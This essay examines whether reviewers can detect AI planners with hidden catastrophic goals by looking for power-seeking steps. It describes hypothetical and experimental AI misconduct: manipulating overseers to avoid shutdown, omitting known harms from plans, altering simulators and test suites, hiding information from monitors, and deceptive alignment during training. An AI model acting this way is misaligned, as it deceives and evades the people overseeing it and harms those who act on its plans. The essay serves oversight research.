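Arbital introduces convergence with an example in which explorers on a distant planet find giant metal pipes crossed by superconducting cables. They don't know what the structure is for, but they can infer that somebody built it, because builders with many different aims would want to move materials and energy efficiently. The explorers infer an agent with some purpose from the presence of a convergent means. The check reasons from absence, which is much harder to justify. Explorers who find no cables can't conclude that the planet has no builders, since some builders may have had no use for cables.

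The entry's definition of convergence allows for exceptions. It considers all computer programs between 20 and 1,000 bits long and keeps those that could serve as workable goals. A strategy is convergent if it seems to be part of the best plan an agent could find for at least 90% of these goals, a threshold the entry calls arbitrary. A strategy could be convergent even if an agent would do better without it for one goal in ten. The entry says that claims of convergence are about "a default or a majority of cases, not a universal generalization".

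Thorstad's point about shuffled values applies here too. In the entry's example, someone who treasures an oak tree won't cut it down for wood, even if doing so would serve most of the other goals they could have had. A planner with a hidden goal likewise chooses the plan that suits its actual goal.

An agent whose goal usually favours a convergent means will still do without it when something else works better. Chess programs often protect their pawns, but they will sacrifice one if that gives them the best chance of checkmate. Similarly, a planner that would normally gather resources may leave them alone if taking them would lose it the reviewers' approval.

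Arbital offers a way to predict how well an agent will do without predicting its method. If a superintelligent AI that wanted paperclips could make 10⁵⁵ of them by absorbing all the matter within reach, we should expect it to end up with at least that many, whatever plan it chose. But the entry makes this argument about an AI that is "initially unopposed". If reviewers would reject the plan to absorb all matter, we can no longer expect at least 10⁵⁵ paperclips, only at least as many as the AI could make with a plan they would approve.

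The contrapositive also fails when "every" becomes "most", because most catastrophic plans can contain traces even if most plans without traces are catastrophic. Suppose reviewers receive 100 plans, of which 90 are catastrophic, and 81 of those 90 contain traces while nine do not. If five of the ten harmless plans also contain no traces, 14 plans pass the check, and nine of them are catastrophic. I made catastrophic plans common to show the logical point. If there were fewer of them, they would make up a smaller share of the plans that pass.

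Small weaknesses in several premises add up. Suppose that Need holds for nine in ten catastrophic plans, and that Excess, Place and Visibility each hold for nine in ten of the plans that satisfy the premises before them. Reviewers could then recognise a trace in only about two-thirds of catastrophic plans (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). This calculation treats the failures as if they occurred by chance, but a capable planner that knew about the check could look for plans in which a premise fails.

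Published proponents of instrumental convergence mostly describe it as a tendency. Omohundro and Bostrom both qualified their claims, and Turner wrote "tend to". In a later essay, Turner allows that it is reasonable to conjecture that optimising an AI hard for success would, by default, make it select dangerous plans. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's theorem has no exceptions, but it covers only agents that more resources would help. The strict argument therefore relies on a stronger thesis than these writers defend. A counterexample to it shows that the check offers no guarantee, but not that they were wrong about the tendency.

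### An incentive that doesn't depend on counting goals

*The Veto Variable*, by Aaron Kingsley Clark, tries to do without "most" by deriving an incentive from the structure of the AI's situation. Let X be how much of its goal the AI expects to achieve if nobody overrides it, v the probability that people will override it, and L the average loss to its goal if they do. The AI then expects to achieve X − vL, whatever its goal is. For example, if X is 100, v is 10% and L is 50, it expects to achieve 95. If it could halve the probability of an override without changing anything else, it would expect 97.5.

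The argument holds only if the goal requires the AI to keep operating for some time and does not depend on people's existence and welfare. The AI must also treat its goal as settled and see no benefit in being overridden. If it thought that people might catch its mistakes, or that their interventions would teach it something about its goal, an override could help the AI more than it hindered it.

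Where these conditions hold, the paper supplies Motive for one convergent means, freedom from correction. But it concedes that "direction without magnitude yields an incentive, not a prediction". The AI could accept the risk of an override, make itself indispensable, influence the people who hold the power to override it, or try to remove that power. To compare these responses, Clark calculates how much each one gains over simply accepting the risk:

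R = qΔ − c − p(d′ − d)

Here q is the probability that the attempt works, Δ is how much of the expected loss it would recover, and c is what the AI gives up to make it. The attempt has probability p of provoking an override that would not otherwise have happened, d′ is the loss from that override, and d = vL is the loss the AI already expected.

In the example, d is 5. Suppose the AI loses 1 by trying to influence the overseers, has a 50% chance of recovering 4, and would lose 60 if it provoked an override. If the chance of provoking one is 20%, R is 2 − 1 − 11 = −10, so the AI does better to accept the risk. If the chance is only 1%, R is 0.45 and the attempt is worthwhile. The break-even point is just under 2%. In both cases, the AI would prefer a lower risk of an override, but in the first it has no reason to act on that preference. Clark calls such a preference a "regret" rather than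 an incentive.

Good reviewers can therefore weaken a planner's reason to include traces, because they make an attempt to gain power more likely to provoke an override. This is the desired result if Need is true, since no catastrophic plan would then pass review. But if Need is false, the planner may still have a catastrophic plan that contains no trace.

Clark also tested whether AI models can work out the argument themselves, giving eight models from different developers only the premises and asking what followed. Of the 79 answers, 76 stated that the possibility of an override lowers what the AI can expect to achieve, and 60 stated that the AI has reason to make an override less likely or less damaging. Six of the eight models gave the full argument in most of their answers. These results show that current models can derive the incentive from the premises, but Clark acknowledges that they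 don't show what goals any deployed system has.

A lower risk of an override is not itself a sign of danger, because a well-behaved AI lowers that risk by earning people's trust. A dangerous one could lower it by distorting the information they rely on, and Clark argues that overseers could not tell the two methods apart from the AI's behaviour. This is a problem for Visibility. A plan might include regular reports to the people who can switch the AI off, for example, and they could not tell from the plan whether the reports would be honest.

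The problem extends to AIs with goals that sound benevolent. An AI whose goal is to maximise the total welfare of humanity has no reason to kill everyone, but it may have reason to manipulate the few people who can override it. If its goal counts only the harm that the manipulation does to those few, that harm is tiny in a total covering billions of people. Everyone else could live comfortably while nobody was able to use the override. Need holds here because the AI's freedom from correction is part of the catastrophe, but reviewers may find the catastrophe very hard to foresee.

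The derivation doesn't apply to goals that the AI can delegate or achieve by starting an irreversible process that continues without it. An AI that wants only to start such a process may not mind if people switch it off a minute later. The derivation also doesn't apply to an AI that plans only a short way ahead, and an AI that stops trying once it has achieved enough may never count the risk of an override against a plan.

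## Hidden goals that are short-term or limited

The Motive premise would be false if an AI could have a catastrophic goal but no use for extra power, either because it plans only a short way ahead or because it stops trying once it has enough.

The strict argument for traces doesn't use Motive, but a counterexample to Motive will usually be a counterexample to Need as well. Suppose a planner has no reason to gather power and still causes a catastrophe by getting what it wants. Unless it gathered power for no reason, it caused the catastrophe without gathering power, which contradicts Need.

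### Short-term goals and limited goals

A goal is short-term, or myopic, if it concerns only outcomes within a short period. It is limited, or bounded, if a finite amount of some result would fully satisfy it. Many everyday requests are both, but a goal can be either without the other:

| | Limited | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term | Ten paperclips by midnight | As many paperclips as possible by midnight |
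| Long-term | One paperclip that lasts a million years | As many paperclips as possible, ever |

*Why might General Intelligences have long term goals?*, a question posted on an online forum, shows how much a goal's date can matter, even when the goal is limited to a single bite of an apple. Someone who wants to bite the apple in their hand now can just bite it. If they want to bite the same apple in a trillion years, they have to protect themselves and the apple from decay and competitors for all that time, and could use every resource there is.

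There is no fixed length at which a goal stops being short-term. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman call a goal long-term if it needs planning on a scale similar to taking over the world, in time, complexity and the number of agents involved. By this standard, winning a chess game and choosing stocks to maximise next week's return are short-term goals, while maximising a company's value over the next decade is a long-term one.

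They also count designing a bridge as short-term, because engineers can test the design before anyone builds it, even though the bridge may stand for a century. So a planner with a short-term goal can write plans with long-lasting effects, most of which don't matter to its goal.

### When an AI has a reason to seek power

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes three sets of conditions that an AI would normally have to meet before it sought power in ways its developers did not intend:

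- Agency: the AI chooses among plans by predicting their results, considers plans that involve seeking power, and follows through on the plan it chooses.
- Motivation: it cares about some outcome in the world, over a long enough period to gain the power and then use it.
- Incentives: taking everything it cares about into account, seeking power is better for it than its best alternative.

An AI that has to finish a coding task in ten minutes may not have time to break into other computers, even if the extra computing power would help. It fails the motivation condition because its time horizon is too short.

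Carlsmith thinks people often neglect the incentive condition. He imagines an employee who could steal $10 million from her company, with a 50% chance of getting away with it. Whether she tries depends on how much she likes her present life, how much she wants the money if she has to spend it on the run, how strongly she objects to lying and stealing, and how much she fears getting caught.

Limited goals often fail the incentive condition. Suppose a planner wants a million paperclips and places no value on extra ones. If an honest plan gives it a 99% chance of getting them, more power can raise that chance by at most one percentage point. Trying to seize a steel company would leave it worse off if the attempt had a 5% chance of ending in shutdown and no paperclips. A planner that wanted as many paperclips as possible might accept that risk, because success could bring it a thousand times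 as many.

Goals that meet these conditions give a planner no reason to gather power, but most of them are harmless. A counterexample to Motive must also lead to catastrophe.

### A planner that wants next week's score

Suppose people ask an AI for a plan to raise grain harvests around the world. A computer will score the plan on Friday of next week by simulating ten years of harvests. The AI's only final goal, unknown to its reviewers, is to get the highest possible score that day.

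The planner has found two plans. One would raise harvests by 20% for as long as people used it. The other would raise them by 30% with a soil treatment that leaves the land permanently barren after about 15 years. The planner has predicted the damage, but the simulation stops at year ten, so the second plan scores higher. The planner submits that plan without mentioning the damage.

If people go on to treat most of the world's farmland, they will permanently lose most of their ability to feed themselves, which is a catastrophe. But the plan gives the planner no land, money or control over anyone. Farmers apply the treatment on their own farms, and the planner could be switched off on Saturday without losing anything it wants.

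The hidden goal matters only if the planner knows about the damage. A planner that sincerely wanted people to eat well could have made the same mistake if it hadn't foreseen the damage. But a planner that foresaw the damage and cared about people would have chosen the other plan.

The planner also gets its score before anyone carries out the plan, so nothing the plan gathers could raise that score. If the score instead depended on the harvest measured a year later, the planner would have a reason to include steps that gave it influence over the people or instruments measuring it, and reviewers might notice those steps.

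The planner could still benefit from controlling the scoring computer, because it could give itself full marks. But it would have to break in before Friday, and the break-in would not be part of the plan under review, so even a successful attempt would leave no trace in the plan. If the computer is secure enough, the planner does better to submit its best plan and wait.

A defender of Motive could say that hiding the damage frees the planner from correction. It does keep people from rejecting this plan, but they keep all their power to reject the next one or switch the planner off. Reviewers who look for steps that gain power won't find a missing sentence about soil. They could find the problem by asking what happens to the soil after year ten, but to answer that they would have to understand the plan's consequences, which a goal-agnostic check was meant to make unnecessary.

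Researchers have found some reward-seeking in current models, so the case has some empirical basis. But it depends on a large task, a score that doesn't reflect the damage, and reviewers who can't see the damage themselves.

### How often such goals would be catastrophic

Defenders of the check can reply that short-term and limited goals are rarely catastrophic, because an agent with such a goal has little reason to fight anyone. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, argues that short time horizons and goals that are easy to achieve make building infrastructure or increasing intelligence less worthwhile relative to working directly on the task. Carlsmith expects people to get a lot of useful work from AI systems that care only about the near future, and suggests using them to look for security flaws or assess whether another AI's proposed action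 is dangerous.

The reply is right that a planner whose goal is Friday's score won't build an army or resist being switched off on Saturday, and removing these dangers is a real gain in safety. But the harm in the grain example comes from indifference rather than conflict. The planner accepts a disaster to gain a few more points, and people carry out the harmful steps for it.

Shortening an AI's horizon can make this kind of harm more likely. An AI that wanted people to prosper forever would protect the soil. If it wanted them to prosper only for the next ten years, it might use up the soil to feed them better now. An AI with a ten-minute horizon would probably be harmless if it acted on its own, because it couldn't do much in that time. The short horizon is less reassuring when people carry out the AI's plan, because they will still be working on it long after the ten minutes are over.

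Harm of this kind might also build up over many decisions. In the discussion of *Some thoughts on risks from narrow non-agentic AI*, one participant argues that firms, governments and people who pursue easily measured objectives are more successful, and so gain control of a growing share of resources. Another doubts that anything pushes the world towards such objectives overall. If the first participant is right, plans that look good on a short-term measure could gradually replace better ones, even if no planner is trying to gain power. Reviewers who looked at each plan separately would see only ordinary proposals with good scores.

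So this reply lowers the probability that a plan without traces is catastrophic, perhaps by a lot for small tasks, but it doesn't show that every catastrophic goal must leave traces.

### Bostrom's paperclip count

Limited goals may not stay limited in practice. Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that an AI told to make exactly a million paperclips could never be completely certain it had succeeded, because it might have miscounted or have false memories. If the paperclips are all it cares about, it always does slightly better by checking again than by stopping, and it can use any amount of computing power to check. *Paperclips broad and narrow scope goals* calls this the over-verification problem.

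This weakens the case for making AI safe by giving it modest goals, but it helps the check, because a planner with a limited goal may still have a reason to gather resources and so may leave a trace.

But the motive is weak. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the planner has failed after one count, and each further independent count misses an error once in a thousand times. If the planner can fix any error it finds, a second count reduces the chance of failure to one in a million, and a third to one in a billion. Suppose also that asking for another counting machine adds a one-in-ten-thousand chance that reviewers will reject the plan. The second count is worth that risk, but the third isn't.

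Bostrom had earlier included a similar condition, writing that an agent with such a goal could seek unlimited resources if doing so had no relevant downside. Carlsmith explains that this condition matters because an AI that can take over the world easily and in many different ways has little reason to fear failure, so even a very small benefit could be enough to make it try. He gives Bostrom's paperclip example as such a case. A planner whose proposals need approval, by contrast, has something to lose by asking for too much.

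### When satisficing blocks the motive

An agent satisfices when it accepts any result that is good enough instead of looking for the best one. In an essay for the technology-ethics institute IEET, John Danaher describes two ways to make the paperclip AI satisfice. The first is to give it a target range, such as 800,000 to 1.5 million paperclips. Bostrom's argument still applies, because the AI can't be certain that the number of paperclips it has made is within the range.

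The second is to let the AI stop once it is, say, 95% confident of having succeeded. This removes the reason to keep counting, since the AI gains nothing from being 99% confident. Bostrom replied that it might still reach 95% by a method that no human would have thought of. Danaher wasn't sure how seriously to take this, because it is hard to say how far-fetched a possibility has to be before we can ignore it.

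Bostrom's reply shows that satisficing doesn't guarantee safety, but it doesn't restore the motive to acquire extra resources. An AI that accepts any plan with more than a 95% chance of success might choose a global steel monopoly over a small workshop, but it has no reason to prefer the monopoly if both clear the threshold. To make the choice predictable, designers would also need to give it a rule for breaking ties, such as choosing the plan that uses the fewest resources. If permitted means can't reach the threshold, the AI has a reason to look for other means.

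A time limit can also block the endless counting. *Paperclips broad and narrow scope goals* discusses Gallow's example of an AI whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible. Gallow says that hoarding resources first would be irrational, because it would delay the milk. The essay replies that the AI could deliver the milk and then convert the Earth into computers to confirm the delivery. If the goal were to deliver the milk within the next ten minutes, nothing the AI did afterwards could affect whether it had achieved the goal.

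The essay concludes that a goal has to be limited in both amount and time to avoid the problem, except for repeated goals, such as making exactly ten million paperclips every year. Taking over the Earth to check this year's count could provoke human resistance or cause an unforeseen geological disaster, and either could ruin next year's production. According to the essay, these risks are greater than the risk that the count is still wrong after thousands of recounts.

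The exception is less convincing, because an AI with a yearly goal and no end date has a reason to make sure it is still running next year and nobody can interfere with production. That gives it an ordinary long-term motive for power, whether or not it worries about its count. Whether it acts on that motive depends on how likely it is to get away with doing so.

### When power comes quickly

A short horizon is not very reassuring if an AI can gain power within it. Carlsmith says the horizon an AI needs depends on how fast it can get power and use it. He expects the most worrying kinds of power-seeking to take a fair amount of patience, but this is a judgement about future AI capabilities. A system that could break into most of the world's computers in an afternoon would need to care only about that afternoon. Under Barak and Edelman's standard, a goal limited to that afternoon would then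 count as long-term.

A more capable planner can find a use for power in a shorter time, so more short-term goals fall under Motive. Reviewers therefore can't infer from a deadline alone that a planner has no motive for power; they also need to know how capable it is.

If people take a month to approve a plan, a planner that cares only about this month can gain nothing from the plan's steps, however capable it is. Slow review therefore removes one reason for short-term planners to seek power through their plans, and with it the traces that the check was supposed to find. The planner can still propose a plan that does damage a year later.

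### Whether training lengthens horizons

Short-term counterexamples would matter much less if training reliably produced long-term goals, but Barak and Edelman argue that it won't. They assume that AI systems will surpass humans in many fields, but they expect this advantage to shrink over longer time horizons, because complex systems become unpredictable however intelligent the forecaster is. As evidence, they cite Swedish army entrance tests, in which future doctors scored higher on average than future chief executives of large companies. They conclude that people assisted by short-term AI systems could compete with an AI that has long-term goals.

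Barak and Edelman also expect developers to train many powerful systems on short-term objectives. They argue that a long-term goal would emerge consistently from such training only if pursuing it helped with the short-term objective. Their example is an AI programmer that gets a reward whenever its code passes a set of tests. If, once in use, it also wrote the tests for its own future code, it could write a faulty test, accepting a low reward now to collect easy rewards later. They think it wouldn't, because training rewarded it for each task separately.

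Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, agreed with much of the essay but thought it left out two ways for long-term goals to arise. He also found the evidence about chief executives weak, because running a company takes experience and several kinds of ability that a single test doesn't measure.

The first way starts with a developer who wants good code and scores an AI on what happens in the hour after release. This works better than scoring the AI by reading its code, but it also rewards the AI for hiding errors, faking user reports or altering logs. Months later, the developer discovers some of this tampering and trains the AI against it. The AI may learn not to tamper, or it may learn to avoid only the tampering that the developer would later discover. In the second case, it has a reason to take into account what happens months from now. Christiano added that this could happen through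 selection alone. If 95% of AI systems had short-term goals and kept getting caught, developers would discard them and keep the 5% with long-term goals, whose behaviour looked better. His "wild guess" was a 40% chance that tampering would become a significant problem if developers kept using roughly the same methods.

The second way is deceptive alignment. An AI that already has any long-term goal has a reason to perform well in training so that training doesn't change the goal. Far more long-term goals than short-term ones would therefore produce good performance. Christiano gave a 25% chance that this would become a serious problem soon enough to matter and would resist simple fixes.

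Edelman replied that companies would themselves pay for much of the damage from tampering, as they do when employees use dishonest accounting, so they would have good reason to investigate it. He and Barak were disputing the claim that only AI systems with long-term goals would be powerful, so he said that refuting them would require deceptive alignment to happen extremely consistently, not just often. Christiano agreed that it would probably be inconsistent, especially if people tried to prevent it, and that this would make the situation much better. But he warned that developers might still end up selecting for it if they found systems without it unsuitable in practice.

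Barak and Edelman concede that short training episodes could accidentally produce an AI with long-term goals, though they expect preventing this to be easier than giving a long-term AI the right goals. Carlsmith thinks longer training episodes make goals that extend beyond the episode more likely. He also notes that an AI trained to be harmless might interpret this as minimising harm even in the distant future, although nobody intended that. But he sees no strong commercial case for AI systems with unlimited time horizons. Growing a company over five years needs a fairly long horizon, but many useful tasks don't.

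Christiano's arguments make it more likely that a hidden goal is long-term, and so that Motive holds for it. The two sides disagree about how often this happens, but neither thinks that training would give every planner a long-term goal, so reviewers should expect a mixture. They should also expect the process Christiano describes to favour planners whose tampering goes unnoticed. If so, the planners with the strongest motive to gather power would also be the best at concealing it, which weakens Visibility.

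### Short-sightedness by design

Some researchers have tried to build AI systems that have no reason to plan far ahead. If they succeed, Motive does not hold for these systems.

Michael Cohen, Badri Vellambi and Marcus Hutter designed such an agent in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2020). It works in fixed-length episodes on a computer in a sealed room, where a human operator gives it rewards. It tries to maximise only the current episode's reward, and opening the door ends the episode. It can influence the outside world through what it tells the operator, but by the time the operator leaves, nothing outside can affect that episode's reward. It therefore has no reason to seek money, followers or copies of itself on other machines.

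The three proved that, under their assumptions, the agent eventually gains at least as much reward as a human mentor would and has no incentive to seek power outside the room. They described this as an exception to the instrumental convergence thesis. The agent could, however, learn a false model of the world in which its reward depends on events after the episode, which would give it a reason to influence them. To prevent this, the design favours models that need less memory, and the proof assumes that the harmful models need more. The agent as described also requires far too much computation to build.

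The proof covers what the agent has a reason to do, not whether the agent's advice is safe to follow. Suppose the operator asks for a way to raise grain harvests and rewards the agent for the most impressive answer. The agent has no goals outside the room, but it also has no reason to mention that its method will ruin the soil in 15 years.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), at Google DeepMind, developed a more practical method called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, or MONA. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent's early actions get credit for later rewards. If a task has two steps with rewards r₁ and r₂, training adjusts the first action to increase r₁ + r₂, so the agent can learn to use its first step to make the second reward easier to get. MONA adjusts the first action to increase only r₁ + a₁, where a₁ is an overseer's rating of how useful the action looks for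 the future. The agent gets no credit for what actually happens later.

They compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning on three kinds of task:

- Delegated oversight: a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, with a reward if it passed. Ordinary training taught the model to write tests that were too easy.
- Encoded reasoning: a language model summarised a loan application without the applicant's sensitive details and then used the summary to decide on the loan. The reward was biased, and ordinary training taught the model to hide the forbidden information in its summaries.
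- Sensor tampering: an agent in a simple grid world was supposed to push one box into a hole, while a camera watched to stop it from pushing more. Ordinary training taught it to block the camera and collect extra rewards.

MONA prevented the undesired strategy in all three settings without requiring the overseers to detect it or giving them any information that ordinary training lacked. The first task resembles Barak and Edelman's AI programmer example. The results support their view that an AI rewarded for each step separately won't do worse on one step to do better on the next. They also support Christiano's worry about training that rewards the final outcome. But the tasks were small, and two of them had only two steps.

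David Lindner, one of MONA's developers, told the podcast AXRP (2025) that the method doesn't prevent all bad behaviour. Within a single step, the agent can still have an incentive to get high approval by bad means. This matters for plan review because a planner that submits a complete plan for approval may be taking only one step. MONA would discourage the planner from using today's plan to make next month's approval easier to get, but it wouldn't stop it from writing a plan that looks better to the overseer than it is, as in the grain example.

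MONA also can't show which goal a system has. It removes the reward for multi-step schemes, but a model that already had a long-term goal could behave well in training for the reason Christiano gave. Reviewers might then mistake it for a short-term planner.

### What remains of the premise

A planner plausibly has a motive to seek power if its goal depends on what happens after the plan begins, and if having more power would help it more than trying to get it would hinder it. These conditions cover many of the goals that worry writers on AI risk, including unlimited long-term goals and some limited ones that the planner can't be sure it has achieved. They also cover short-term goals if the planner can gain and use power quickly enough. They don't cover a planner that gets everything it wants before anyone carries out its plan, or one for which the permitted means are already good enough.

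To restrict the check to the goals that Motive covers, reviewers would have to know when the planner's goal will be settled and how much would satisfy it. A goal-agnostic check was supposed to work without such facts about the goal.

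## Single decisive harms and dangerous designs

Need is the premise that a planner must gather convergent means to cause a catastrophe. The grain planner is a counterexample because it ruined farmland without gaining any power, but that case relied on a goal that was settled within a week. Need would fail more widely if one act or one published design could cause a catastrophe, because planners with long-term goals could then cause one without gaining power too.

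### The fusion generator

In 2020 John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, described a design of this kind in *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario*. Someone asks GPT-N, an imagined successor to the language models of the time, for a fusion generator cheap and simple enough to build in a garage. The design works as promised, the user publishes it online, and the world soon has cheap, clean power. But the generator can easily be turned into a bomb. GPT-N would have said so truthfully if the user had thought to ask, but nothing prompted it to mention the danger. Other people eventually notice, and then anyone with a garage can build a thermonuclear weapon.

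Nobody can recall a design once people everywhere have copied it. Wentworth used this point to argue against making AI safe by limiting it to actions people can undo. He argued that sharing information is irreversible, and that an AI that can't share information can do very little. He also objected to relying on users to ask the right questions. That works for a table saw, whose dangers are obvious, but people want powerful AI for problems too complicated for them, where they are least likely to know what to ask.

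In the discussion that followed, one participant compared each use of such a system to a roll of the dice. If the designers remove a danger, they roll once, but if they leave it to the users, every use is another roll. A commenter replied that accident rates have been falling for centuries as people learn how accidents happen, so the rolls could become rare enough that their total stays small. This is a fair point about accidents people can learn from, but it is less reassuring for a design that does irreversible damage the first time.

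Another commenter doubted that getting a design would be the only obstacle, since a bomb-maker would also have to obtain materials and avoid attention. If so, this generator would be much less dangerous than Wentworth supposed. But the case against Need requires only that some useful design, for fusion or anything else, have a dangerous second use that many people could manage.

GPT-N has no hidden goal in this scenario. One commenter explained how a system that only imitates human writing could produce the dangerous design. If 99% of the people who invented such a generator saw the danger and kept quiet, the only articles about it would come from the other 1%, and a system that imitated those articles would describe the generator without a warning.

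### Adding a hidden goal

Now suppose that GPT-N does have a hidden goal, which is for as many people as possible to die. It could submit many generator designs and picks this one because of the bomb. The plan can still have the same text, with the same drawings, parts list and running costs, and the same warning left out. Reviewers who read only the text cannot tell the two planners apart.

The hidden goal changes how often dangerous designs turn up. If one workable design in a thousand has a catastrophic second use, a planner that ignores such uses will submit a dangerous design about once in a thousand tasks, while a planner that selects for them could submit one every time. The hidden goal may also change the planner's answers to reviewers. Wentworth's GPT-N would tell them about the bomb if they asked, but a planner whose goal is for people to build bombs has a reason to call the design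 safe, so reviewers would have to ask someone else.

The planner gathers no money, computers or staff in either case, and people could switch it off the day after it submits the design. The bomb-makers do have to gather materials, so a defender could reword Need to cover power that anybody gathers. But Place would then fail, because the bomb-makers gather the materials later, on their own initiative, and no step in the plan gathers anything.

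### Misuse by other people

A common reaction is that the scenario concerns misuse, so it doesn't count against a check for misaligned planners. One commenter called it a story about dangerous technology becoming available to everyone. On this view, GPT-N did what its user wanted, and the remedy is to keep such models from the public and control what people can do with them.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish people using an AI to pursue harmful goals from an AI behaving in ways people didn't intend. Wentworth's scenario doesn't quite fit either description. The user meant well, and the bomb-makers need only the published design. One commenter agreed that restricting access to the AI is necessary but argued that it isn't enough, because a small group of trusted users who wanted to help the world could ask for the generator design and release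 it without realizing that it could help people make bombs.

Once we add the hidden goal, the planner is misaligned and achieves that goal through other people's misuse of its design. Restricting access doesn't remove this danger, because the planner's own reviewers would release the design. Another commenter suggested that an AI should help only when it believes the user understands the consequences. This rule would have prevented the original accident, but it doesn't remove the danger here either, because it relies on the planner to follow it sincerely.

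### Goals that value harm

TurnTrout made an exception to his conjecture for goals that value harm for its own sake. With the generator, a planner with such a goal can kill people without gathering power, so it doesn't have to leave a trace.

Some malicious goals do require power. A commenter on Turner's post observed that an AI opposed to everything people want could do worse than an asteroid strike, which at least prevents torture. To make people suffer for centuries, an AI would have to keep them alive and under its control throughout, whereas to kill them it would need to succeed only once.

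Defenders of the check can reply that hardly any goals involve destruction for its own sake. Developers train AI systems to write code or design drugs, and hating humanity doesn't help with either task.

*The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, gives some reasons to doubt this. Amodei rejects the claim that training will inevitably make AI systems seek power. He thinks it wrongly assumes that a model pursues one narrow goal, whereas real models pick up a wide range of humanlike motives from the text they learn from. But he thinks some of those motives could be destructive without being "power-seeking, exactly." A model might imitate the rebellious AIs of science fiction, conclude that humanity deserves extermination for how it treats animals, or decide that it is playing a video game and has to defeat all the other players.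 It might also develop a personality that we would call paranoid or violent in a person.

Amodei offers these as possibilities and doesn't estimate how likely each one is, but the example about animals points to a gap in the defenders' reply. An AI that wanted to protect animals might see human deaths as a means to that goal, without valuing them for their own sake. The goals that matter therefore include any that people's absence would satisfy, such as an end to hunting or industrial pollution. These may still be a small share of the goals an AI could have, which would make this kind of catastrophe less likely but would not make Need true.

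### Accidents and the energy grid

If the AI in Turner's power-grid example set off a nuclear war by mistake, the case isn't a counterexample to the claim about hidden goals, because no hidden goal led to the war. But it does mean that a plan without traces can be catastrophic, and reviewers need to know that.

A grid can also fail because an AI is very good at getting a high score. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, imagine a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. Its score depends on the number of outages and on whether its code passes regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds to reduce outages and alters the simulator so that its code still passes. This creates a serious risk of a catastrophic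 blackout. An agent that acted at random would be much safer, because it would be unlikely to write a change that anyone accepted.

Reviewers who looked for traces would have a chance of catching this agent, because it frees itself from correction by altering the simulator people use to check its work. But if the simulator didn't test for this danger, the agent would only have to loosen the thresholds, which would gain it no power.

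Marklund and colleagues also prove a general result about agents that maximise a fixed objective. They ask how much information about people's true preferences the objective must contain if a very capable agent is to avoid catastrophe. Under their assumptions:

information needed ≥ D / p

D measures how far the safety threshold lies above what people could expect from an agent with an arbitrary objective. In typical cases, it grows with the amount of information needed to pick out one safe outcome. p is the average probability that a capable agent could bring about the most attainable outcome if it tried. When p is tiny, any one safe outcome will probably be impossible to achieve, so the designers have to describe a great many. For the coding agent, Marklund and colleagues suggest terabytes of information for each outcome, and perhaps millions or billions of outcomes.

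Catastrophe follows in the proof because the agent picks its favourite outcome with too little information about what people value, and most outcomes are worth little to them. Power plays no part in the proof. This doesn't refute Need, because the theorem doesn't specify how the agent reaches that outcome, and it may well gather resources on the way. The basic version assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. An extension allows for groups of similar outcomes but still treats the groups as independent.

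### Surviving the aftermath

An agent more plausibly needs to acquire resources first if it wants something after the catastrophe. AI systems run on computers that need electricity, spare parts and repairs, all of which depend on people. An AI that wanted to make paperclips for the next million years would defeat its own purpose by killing everyone tomorrow. It would first need machines that could run power stations and make computer chips, and a plan to acquire them would contain a conspicuous trace.

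Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research institute RAND, describes a similar requirement in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025). His team studied whether an AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, disease or climate change. They concluded that it would have to aim for extinction, control the physical systems involved, win people's help and hide its actions, and be able to carry on without people. A disaster that killed 99.99% of humanity would still leave more than 800,000 people, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The AI would therefore have to take further steps after society began to collapse. Vermeer adds that none of the team's extinction scenarios could happen by accident.

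Sienicki and Sienicki say that any argument for extinction has to explain why intervention, adaptation and recovery would all fail. Evidence that an AI could start a disaster isn't evidence that those responses would fail. A single decisive act may therefore be only the first step a planner would have to take.

Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* disputes how difficult those later stages would be. Once people had lost control, an AI would have no reason to hurry, because it could spend billions of years carrying out its plans. This is an objection to Vermeer's optimism, but it also supports Need, because the AI in this account takes control before it kills people.

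These arguments make it plausible that causing human extinction requires power, but Vermeer's team deliberately excluded global disasters and social collapse that some people would survive. If anyone could destroy a city from their garage, hundreds of millions of people might survive in scattered settlements and never regain most of what they had lost. That would also be a catastrophe, and the planner would not have to do anything more after releasing the design.

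Some planners also don't need to survive to achieve their goals. If a planner's only goal is people's deaths, or an end to hunting, that goal can be met after its own computers have stopped working.

Even a planner that wants something after the catastrophe may not prepare to survive it. Suppose it expects to achieve 10 units of its goal by cooperating with people, or 100 units if it causes a catastrophe and survives. It will prefer the catastrophe only if its chance of surviving is above 10%. If that chance is 1% without preparation, the planner will either prepare, which leaves a trace, or cooperate. But suppose it expects people to replace it next month with a system that has other goals, so it would achieve nothing by cooperating. A 1% chance of 100 units is then better than nothing, and it may take the risk without preparing. People may also have already made the preparations it needs,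 by automating their power stations and chip factories for their own reasons.

### Seeking power as well

An AI with a direct route to its goal might still seek power. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, consider the objection that a very capable AI would often find specialised methods that work better than gathering power. They answer that an AI that can do many things at once could take the direct route and also gather power as a secondary measure. Similarly, drinking water may be the most important thing people do to stay alive, but they look after their health in other ways too. The AI might even find actions that serve both purposes.

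This makes traces more likely, but it supports only Motive, because the planner could cause the catastrophe without the extra power. The planner may also do better to submit the generator design alone, since an unexplained request for power could lead to the direct route being rejected too.

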